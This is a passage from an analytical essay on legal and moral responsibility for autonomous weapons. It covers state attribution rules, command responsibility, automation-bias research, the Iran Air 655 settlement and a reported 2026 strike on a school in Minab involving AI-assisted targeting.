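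A state makes more of the decisions about an autonomous weapon than any other candidate. It decides what kind of weapon it wants, pays for it, reviews whether it may lawfully use it, trains the soldiers and sends them to war. It also makes some choices that look like engineering. A notice for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing, published on UNODA's page for the 2026 expert meetings, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how humans and machines will interact. For example, a ministry that will only buy a munition that displays its software version and current error rate will probably get one that commanders can understand better.

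A state also outlasts its officials. By the time an inquiry opens, the person who accepted a software update may have retired and the minister may have lost an election, but the state's obligations pass from one government to the next. A state can also raise taxes to pay compensation, whereas a brigade commander can't compensate three bereaved families for their lost income, and a supplier may have gone bankrupt.

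These points show that a state can control a weapon and answer for it, but not that it did either in a particular strike. International law has detailed rules about when a state must answer for a weapon's use, but they barely cover whether the state controlled the weapon.

### When conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Attribution, the step that treats somebody's conduct as the state's, is needed because, as the commission's commentary explains, a state can't act on its own. Some human being has to do something or fail to do it. Four of the articles matter most for weapons:

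- Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, whatever their rank or function. A private soldier counts, as do a defence ministry and a parliament.
- Article 5 covers people and companies outside the state's own structure if its law empowers them to exercise governmental authority and they are acting in that capacity. A firm with legal authority to run a base's air defences might qualify, but a firm that merely sells munitions would not.
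- Article 7 makes the state responsible even if an organ, or a body empowered in this way, exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it was acting in its official capacity.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, without having any official status.

In war, a separate rule applies under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. It makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces. Many lawyers read this as covering even what soldiers do privately, which Article 7 would leave out. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the same rule appears in the Hague Convention of 1907. Most lawyers also regard it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

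An ordinary strike is easy to attribute to a state because the conduct of the soldier who releases the munition is the state's conduct. Governments rarely contest this. Türkiye objected to much of the draft text during the September 2026 negotiations, but its delegate told the expert group that a state's responsibility for its own organs "is not in dispute", even when they act beyond their authority or against instructions, according to the United Nations transcript.

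### Control over people

The cases on Article 8 concern control over people, usually armed groups that a foreign state supports. That makes the article a doubtful source for an account of who controls an autonomous weapon, even though it uses the word "control".

The United States financed, trained, equipped and supplied the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, and helped select their targets. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this support was not enough to make the contras' abuses the conduct of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for what its own people had done, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

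The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. In *Tadić* (1999), it had to decide whether the fighting in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on how closely the Bosnian Serb forces were tied to Belgrade. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough. The state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, as well as finance or equip it, but need not direct each operation.

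The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), while accepting that it might be used to classify conflicts. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that Serbia had neither instructed them to do so nor effectively controlled that operation. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide.

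Neither test settles who controls a machine. Suppose a state gives an allied militia a stock of radar-hunting munitions. Only the state's engineers can change the target profile, but the militia decides when and where to launch. Each strike reflects the state's choice of what to hit, so the munitions track its reasons to a considerable extent. But the state probably lacks effective control of the militia's operations. If so, the strikes are not its conduct, although it might be responsible for supplying the munitions.

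A state can also be responsible for a weapon that isn't following the state's reasons. Suppose one of its soldiers, against orders, disables a restriction that keeps a munition away from hospitals and then releases the munition. The munition now follows the soldier's reasons and goes against the ministry's, but Article 7 still makes the state responsible. This is sensible as law, because a government should not escape its obligations whenever its soldiers disobey, but it means a finding of state responsibility doesn't show that the weapon was following the state's reasons.

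If the law treated an autonomous weapon like an armed group, a state would be responsible for what the weapon did only if it controlled the weapon closely enough. A government could then reduce its responsibility by making its weapons more autonomous. Lawyers can avoid that result by treating the weapon as equipment and asking who used it.

### Whether anyone acts when the weapon strikes

That solution requires a human act to attribute. A soldier released the munition, but nobody decided to hit the truck, so one might doubt that attacking the truck was anybody's act.

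Paola Gaeta, a specialist in international criminal law, addressed this doubt in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2023). She examined different conceptions of an act and argued that the user of an autonomous weapon always performs the material act of the attack, even when the weapon engages something the user never intended. She considered the strike unquestionably an act of the state when the user belongs to the state's armed forces. If it were not, a state could kill civilians in breach of IHL and have no responsibility for it, simply because of the kind of weapon it chose.

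Gaeta's conclusion is persuasive for a munition that searches a limited area for 40 minutes. Someone who leaves a trap has injured whoever steps in it, even without knowing who that would be. If a weapon patrols for months under successive crews and software versions, it is less natural to call what it does one soldier's act. The state is then easier to identify than the individual, since every crew belongs to it. A criminal conviction also requires more than performing the act.

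Bérénice Boutin argues in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a state may be responsible for wrongly using military AI, and also for failing to ensure, while developing or acquiring a system, that it could comply with international law. The state may also be responsible in connection with what allies or private companies do.

The earlier failures fit the idea of control better than the strike does. When a ministry accepts a munition without checking its error rate, identifiable officials make a decision on a known date, with time to think and the power to refuse. Any breach lies in that decision or omission, so it does not matter whether anyone intended the later strike. The duty to review the legality of new weapons applies at this stage.

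### When a breach depends on what somebody knew

State responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation as well as attribution, and breach causes more difficulty. The commission's articles contain no general requirement that a state be at fault. Whether intention or knowledge matters depends on the obligation, and several rules of IHL refer to what people knew or expected.

A strike can kill civilians without breaching the rules on proportionality or target verification. Proportionality depends on the civilian harm that attackers expect, not the harm that follows. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective, but what is feasible depends on the information and time they had.

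In the made-up example of the 200 civilian trucks, the looser threshold raises the chance of a false match from 2 to 33 per cent. If a false match kills three people on average, the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 0.06 to about 1. A commander with the old figures would approve the mission believing the risk was about one-sixteenth of its true level. Suppose the ministry has the new figure in its files, but nobody who planned the attack has read it. The state then expected either 0.06 deaths or about one, depending on whose knowledge counts as the state's.

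The 2001 articles have rules for attributing conduct to a state but no general rule for combining what different officials knew. Saying that the state knew because its ministry knew attributes to the state a judgement that nobody in it made. It is safer to treat the ministry's failure to give the commander the current error rate as the breach. That failure is itself an omission by a state organ, and a party that leaves its commanders with obsolete figures has not taken every feasible precaution.

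A tribunal has reasoned similarly about human pilots. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft attacking the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia dropped cluster bombs around a school and killed more than 50 civilians. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war, did not believe that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It inferred a lack of care from how far the bombs had fallen from their target and from Eritrea's failure to act afterwards to prevent a repetition. It did not have to identify which pilot, planner or technician had made the mistake.

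This considerably weakens the claim that autonomous weapons leave a gap in state responsibility. A state whose munitions keep hitting the wrong targets will find it hard to show that it took proper care. But we could infer a lack of care partly because the error was so large. If a well-tested munition kills civilians through an error of a kind and frequency that everyone had reasonably accepted, there may be no breach, in which case the state owes the families nothing under the law of state responsibility.

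### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. No court could then convict anyone of a war crime. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim, and Crootof proposed that international law recognise "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state would be responsible even if no individual had committed a crime.

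In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons and to lawful acts too. States would have to pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, and nobody would need to determine what the ministry knew or the commander expected.

International law already has such a regime for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. States accepted that convention when few launched anything and accidents were likely to be rare. Civilian deaths in war are common, and the countries with the largest armed forces would have to pay the most, so Crootof's proposal is likely to meet far more resistance.

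Her proposal gives states a financial reason to test their weapons and keep commanders' briefings up to date, even if no court ever examines a particular strike. The strength of that reason depends on how much a state would have to pay. A rich state might decide that compensating a few families each year is cheaper than fixing a threshold. War torts would bring victims money, but they would not make the state any more of a controlling agent, because a state can be held liable for harm without having controlled the weapon that caused it.

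### Iran Air 655

A state can pay for a mistaken strike and still fall far short of answering for it, as the best-known case shows. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an approaching airliner for a fighter. The crew fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles, but the captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards the ship.

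Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1992, a US appeals court dismissed relatives' claims against the government and the makers of the ship's systems, which left the families dependent on whatever the two governments agreed. The governments settled in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the 248 Iranians who had died, at 300,000 dollars for each wage earner and 150,000 for each of the others. It did not admit legal liability, and the International Court of Justice never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

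The settlement supports the argument that a state lasts and can pay. The obligation to deal with the claim survived two changes of president, from Ronald Reagan, who was in office when the ship fired, to Bill Clinton, who was in office when the families' governments settled. But the settlement took nearly eight years, and the families received money without an official finding about who should have done what differently, which one would need to know to prevent another such mistake.

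A state can be clearly responsible in law while victims have no practical way to hold it accountable. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to make reparation. The United States refused to accept the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without receiving any court-ordered compensation. The court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented in some way. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), it also upheld a state's immunity from suits in another country's courts over what its armed forces did in wartime.

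### What states wrote about responsibility

In the CCW negotiations, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS made states, parties to armed conflict and individuals responsible and accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons. Parties to armed conflict include rebel forces as well as governments. The draft did not name companies, although their engineers are covered as individuals. It also gave states several further duties, such as ensuring that individuals are accountable, so a state would answer for its own conduct and set up ways to hold its people accountable for theirs.

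Delegations reworked these paragraphs in the last week before the group adopted its report. The table compares the December draft with the revised text they discussed on 3 September 2026, as it appears in the United Nations transcript.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Revised text, the day before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties to conflict and individuals, for decisions about the weapons, with the whole life cycle in view | The same three, for decisions about the weapons' use |
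| Preventing violations | States must act against violations by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction | States must act against violations relating to use of the weapons under their jurisdiction |
| Handling incidents | States must have effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action | States must have effective internal mechanisms, with no mention of investigating or reporting |

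The change from decisions about the weapons to decisions about their use could matter a good deal, because accepting a software update at the ministry may not count as use in the way that releasing a munition plainly does. Yet Boutin's argument suggests that a state's control is most real when it accepts such an update. In the debate that week, the United States had also proposed deleting the sentence about the life cycle as unclear, while Pakistan attached particular importance to keeping it.

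On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that he had shortened the paragraph on internal mechanisms to its essence to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The British delegate said that the shortened sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for. Russia wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to", the United States suggested "need to", and Panama asked to keep "must". The Chair left the choice open when the formal reading ended. The report that the group adopted the following night includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" restates an existing obligation and binds each state only as far as it was already bound.

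Delegations also disagreed about the words "responsible" and "accountable". The American delegate explained that some people treat them as synonyms, while others use "accountable" more narrowly, for holding rule-breakers to account. On the narrower usage, a state can be responsible for a strike, as the United States may well have been for Flight 655, even though nobody was ever held to account.

Türkiye's comments point to the same difficulty. It readily accepted state responsibility but wanted to soften the duty to ensure individual accountability, because it thought the law had not settled which individual is criminally responsible when a weapon selects its own target. The Chair replied that the text referred to traceability, predictability and reliability precisely because of this difficulty. If governments accept responsibility in their own name but leave individual accountability uncertain,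 people within the state could treat the state's responsibility as a reason not to answer for the weapon's use themselves.

### Who decides what counts as control

Russia holds that each state should choose the forms and methods of human control, which would make the state the judge of its own control. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It described the paragraph on internal mechanisms as an attempt to interfere in states' domestic affairs.

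There is a case for leaving the methods to states, because armed forces organise themselves differently and one country's procedures may make no sense in another. A treaty that required particular documents would achieve little. When the draft mentioned rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force, the Russian delegate explained that his country's forces have no such concept and cover the matter in other kinds of documents.

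However, discretion over methods is different from discretion over results. Pakistan observed that the paragraph left each state free to decide how to set up the internal mechanisms but still required them to be effective. It added that customary law already obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The United Nations recorded that Austria, which had warned of diverging national interpretations, wanted a protocol to draw the line between what is acceptable and what is not. Stop Killer Robots took a stricter view in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapons.

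The campaign's claim is too strong as a description of the law, since Article 7 makes states responsible for soldiers they have failed to control. It is more plausible as a claim about what makes responsibility worth having. If a state may call any arrangement "control", finding it responsible after a strike does not show whether anyone could have prevented the deaths. An outside standard could require the state to show that its weapons meet the tracking condition, without prescribing a particular procedure.

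### The state and the weather radar

In the invented case, the brigade's release of the munition and the ministry's acceptance of the update are both the state's conduct under Article 4, so there is no need to show that the state effectively controlled anyone. Breach is the harder issue. The commander's decision may have been reasonable on the figures in the briefing, but the state could have corrected those figures and did not, and a tribunal could well find that it had failed to take feasible precautions. The state would then have to compensate the three families. Its claim to have been in control is much weaker. Parliament had asked for human control and the ministry could have rejected the update, but the company chose the new threshold, and nobody in the state decided that the higher rate of false matches was acceptable. The state is the right body to answer for the deaths, but it had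 accepted the threshold used in the strike without examining it.

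## Can a military command be the controlling agent?

A state uses its weapons through its armed forces, where authority to order an attack passes down a chain of command. A military command is closer to the strike than a ministry is. It chooses the area and time, and can often call off the attack. Its headquarters also has procedures for turning staff reports into a single decision, as a group agent must. But the officer who gives the order may know little about the target, and the crew who carry it out may know even less.

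### Who decides what in the targeting cycle

NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which repeat throughout a campaign.

| Phase | Who mainly decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Political leaders and senior commanders | What the campaign should achieve and what is off limits |
| Target development | Intelligence analysts and legal advisers | What an object is, and whether it belongs on a target list |
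| Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Which weapon would work, and what civilian harm to expect |
| Commander's decision | The commander and staff | Which targets to attack, and which unit will do it |
| Planning and execution | The unit and its crews | The route, the timing and the release |
| Assessment | Crews and analysts | What the attack achieved, and whether to repeat it |

The execution phase contains a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners, followed a routine mission through these steps in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night in cloud and heavy rain. The pilot's briefing package describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the expected civilian harm, the recommended bombs and the points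 to aim at.

To find the target, the pilot flies to coordinates that somebody programmed beforehand. Fixing it normally means confirming its identity, but the pilot can't see through the cloud and relies on the checks that staff made before takeoff. Tracking takes no effort because a compound doesn't move. The target step requires considering the law and the risk to civilians, which intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already done, so the pilot only loads the coordinates. If the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may not need further permission. To engage, the pilot presses a switch when the computer indicates a good moment, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report that the bomb hit, but not what it did.

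The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful. This pilot may lack substantive control by the standard Roff and Moyes set for pressing a "fire" button, even though an F-16 is an ordinary crewed aircraft. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue the point either way, because the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. She thinks it is more useful to ask how the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions. Under what she calls distributed control, several people make those decisions at different times, in some cases before anyone has chosen a weapon.

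This description of how air forces work is convincing, and it refutes the idea that control lies in the moment when somebody pulls a trigger. It gives less reason to think that a command controls an autonomous weapon. In the F-16 mission, an analyst had examined the particular compound and judged it a military objective. When a munition searches an area for radars, nobody makes that judgement about the particular object it hits. The target profile and its threshold replace target development, and engineers outside the command may have set both. An organisation can spread control among its members without losing it only if somebody in the organisation still makes each important decision.

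### Good procedure or a human decision each time

The Dutch researcher Mark Roorda argued that NATO's existing targeting process can keep autonomous weapons under human control, even if no human takes part in the final attack. On this view, commanders who follow the process properly will release a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they release it anywhere else, they are to blame, and their decision is easy to identify. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a prominent campaigner against these weapons, holds that a human must take a "near-time decision" to begin each individual attack. In 2012 he added that this person needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision.

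Roorda could approve a 40-minute search over 40 square kilometres if the staff had studied the area and the munition's error rate. For the same mission, Asaro would want somebody to examine each vehicle before the munition struck it. That person might notice civilian markings on a truck, which earlier planning would not reveal.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control at a distance, so they agree with Roorda in principle. They also agree with him that legal roles matter, because a person's recognised duties help determine what we can hold them responsible for. But their assessment of the facts in 2018 was closer to Asaro's. They thought that the robots of the time could not cope with an unstructured battlefield, where some fighters look like civilians, and that a machine starting attacks there unsupervised would be out of control. They also doubted that procedure alone would make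 commanders understand such a weapon.

To show how much there is to understand, they cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Before sending out an autonomous drone, Saxon wrote, a general would have to consider:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with IHL in that particular place;
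- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision than usual;
- whether the general or the staff can deactivate it immediately;
- whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how much technical, operational and legal training its operators have had.

A general can learn from the staff how well the operators are trained. But to judge whether the drone can comply with the law in a particular valley, the general has to rely on tests that a company or a ministry ran, probably somewhere else and perhaps on an older version of the software. Saxon also warned that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment commanders consider acceptable.

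Asaro's rule has a similar weakness. It guarantees that a person will be present when the attack begins, but someone with 20 seconds and a blurred image may add little. He tries to exclude such cases by requiring time and information, which makes the rule much stronger but much harder to follow. For example, a ship's crew defending against an incoming missile can't deliberate about each shot. A command probably needs careful preparation for every mission, and a late human check wherever a sensor could show something that planners didn't know.

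### Orders written before deployment

Some weapons act too fast for a person to check them at the last moment, and others act so rarely that the person watching them stops paying attention. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders think through the use of such weapons beforehand and record their conclusions in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

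The planning would take place largely in simulation. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down a fast system or speeding up a slow one until people could follow each of its decisions. The resulting directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and state who is responsible for functions the manufacturer designed and for behaviour the commander authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review. Devitt suggests as a general rule that a higher commander must understand the directive for every system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use, which is close to what the tracing condition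 requires.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives do little to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that its tasks can be kept narrow. But a machine that can't depart from the plan also can't detect when the plan no longer fits. She gives the example of software that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure may be badly wrong in fog, or when the enemy sets up cardboard cut-outs to deceive the software.

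In medicine, misleading information can undermine a patient's directive. Devitt applies the same principle to officers, arguing that a commander who received only part of the relevant facts did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. If armies adopted this principle, they would have a strong reason to record what they told the commander as well as what the commander ordered.

### Two routes to a commander's criminal liability

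Lawyers use "command" broadly. Devitt quotes one account on which a machine is under command as long as an identifiable person directs its activities and answers for its behaviour. Criminal liability is much narrower, and a commander can incur it in two ways that people often confuse.

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander is directly liable for committing or ordering a crime. An officer who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses artillery. Mistakes are harder to prosecute. Article 30 generally requires that the accused meant to bring about the result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have read such knowledge as requiring virtual certainty. The 33 per cent chance of a false match in the example of the 200 trucks falls far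 short of that, so a commander who knew the figure and released the munition anyway might escape conviction at that court for attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for that crime, and a national court might convict the officer of manslaughter or neglect of duty.

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to deal with other people's crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecution of a military commander has to prove that:

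1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
2. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution;
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control over those forces.

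People turn to this doctrine for autonomous weapons because its "should have known" standard covers careless commanders, who mostly escape liability under Article 30. Civilian superiors, such as ministry officials, are harder to convict because prosecutors must prove that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Command responsibility presupposes a crime by a subordinate, and a munition can't commit one. It has no intention or knowledge, so its strike on a weather-radar truck is not a subordinate's war crime that the commander failed to prevent. The duty to refer offenders for prosecution also makes no sense for a piece of equipment. A court could stretch "forces" to include machines and drop the requirement of a guilty mind, but it would then be convicting commanders of war crimes for carelessness with a weapon, which is a new offence.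 There may be good reasons to create one, but legislators should do so openly, so that commanders know the standard in advance.

Command responsibility works as usual if the subordinate is a person. Suppose a captain releases munitions over a town, knowing that they can't search it without hitting civilians. A brigade commander who should have known and did nothing may be liable for the captain's crime. Convictions are still difficult. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba over crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018. They held, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. Officers who send a weapon beyond radio contact will probably make a similar argument about distance.

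### Whether people really check the machine

Roorda and Asaro assume that a person with authority over a weapon will exercise that authority. Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when it is wrong, gives reason to doubt this.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described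 as highly competent.

The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers worse at judging a machine's advice than no course would. However, the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the general public doing a low-stakes task, and officers may behave differently.

Higher imagined stakes don't necessarily make people more careful. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported two simulated experiments in which participants decided whether people in briefly shown images were enemies to kill or civilians to spare. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases. About 70 per cent of their first answers were right, but only about half were right after they heard the robot's answer.

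Those participants weren't soldiers either. The military researcher Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at two US war colleges in 2023 and found them wary of AI-enabled weapons, especially without human oversight. His survey experiment measured attitudes, and an officer who distrusts machines in a questionnaire may still follow one during an attack. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews, who had seconds to act, had trained to trust it. People can also misread a system's correct data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did with Iran Air Flight 655.

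A formal approval step can therefore have very little effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch three-quarters of the errors leave 5 wrong targets on the list, while reviewers who catch a quarter leave 15. In both cases a human has approved every remaining target, so an inquiry can't tell from the approvals alone how much control the reviewers had.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that humans in automated systems, such as these reviewers, may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a panel light misled operators about whether a valve had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot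 disconnected, leaving pilots with little practice in manual flight at high altitude to fly the aircraft. Investigators and the press focused on the operators' errors, though designers had shaped the situations in which those errors occurred.

Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent. A reviewer who had an hour and the right images, and approved a strike on a school anyway, deserves blame. But Devitt argues that soldiers aren't responsible if their diminished role has taken away their independence, awareness of the situation and ability to act. A command that gives an officer final approval without these things has arranged for the officer to take the blame without being in control.

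### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the war's deadliest reported strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at at least 175. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to most reports, more than 100 of the dead were children.

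The evidence points clearly to the United States. Just Security cited fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and footage of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. No other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

The school was once inside the base. A wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website. The preliminary inquiry, as Just Security summarised it, blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which means the school was still classed as part of the base. The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written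 a note, but others missed it, and the military's systems were not connected to one another.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials described the usual targeting procedure. The base would have been on a list that the US military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anybody did. Without that comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the list.

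US forces chose and ranked targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It merges satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, suggests targets and weapons, and reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it and summarised documents, among other tasks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) described Maven as a data-fusion and decision-support program. It is not itself an autonomous weapon. People approved the targets and launched the missiles, and a Tomahawk used this way flies to a location people have given it.

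Reports differ on how much the software contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed. In October, EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts are compatible if Maven drew on the faulty list, since it would then have repeated an existing error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that platforms like Maven can flag the age of their data and prompt further checks. It argues that if old data caused the strike, somebody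 failed to set these functions up properly.

Outlook India reported that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. None of these statements establishes what that human knew. Amodei's answer also shows that a supplier may learn little about how its product is used.

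The Pentagon has released very little. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a television interviewer "we're still investigating", and that Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a part. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. An independent investigation began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cited CNN. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence, but the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Crust News'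 *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly finished for months and would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

The US military has investigated an attack more quickly before. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon published a redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital.

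The same reasoning could protect individuals in the Minab case. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular officer knew. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. The state's responsibility is much easier to argue, because the United States has a duty to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch (2026) said it clearly had not.

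The speed of the campaign made the command more dependent on its old target files, but its leaders could still have had them rechecked. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up. The 86-second figure exaggerates the haste, since analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. If a team needed half an hour to compare old and new images of one site, about 21 teams working around the clock could have rechecked all 1,000 in a day, and 21 teams is a small number for the US military.

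If the reports are right, the Minab strike suggests that neither Roorda's condition nor Asaro's is enough. The command had a detailed targeting procedure, and humans reviewed the target shortly before the attack, but the analyst's note still did not reach the person who approved the strike. Autonomous weapons would not remove this problem. A weapon that selects its own targets could detect a playground missing from an old database, but could also repeat an error in its target profile many times before anybody notices.

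### The brigade and its briefing

In the invented case, the brigade controlled where and when the munition searched, but it had no control over the matching threshold and did not know that the threshold had changed. The commander is unlikely to be directly liable for a war crime, because the commander neither intended to hit a civilian truck nor knew that the munition would do so. Command responsibility does not apply, because the munition can't commit a crime and the ministry's officials are not the commander's subordinates. Moral blame depends on whether the commander had reason to question the briefing. Saxon's list would have prompted questions about how the munition would perform in that area, and a control directive tied to a named software version could have stopped the release if somebody had first compared that version with the one installed. Without such a check, the command controlled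 the mission but not what the munition would treat as a target.

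## Can the companies that build the weapon be the controlling agent?

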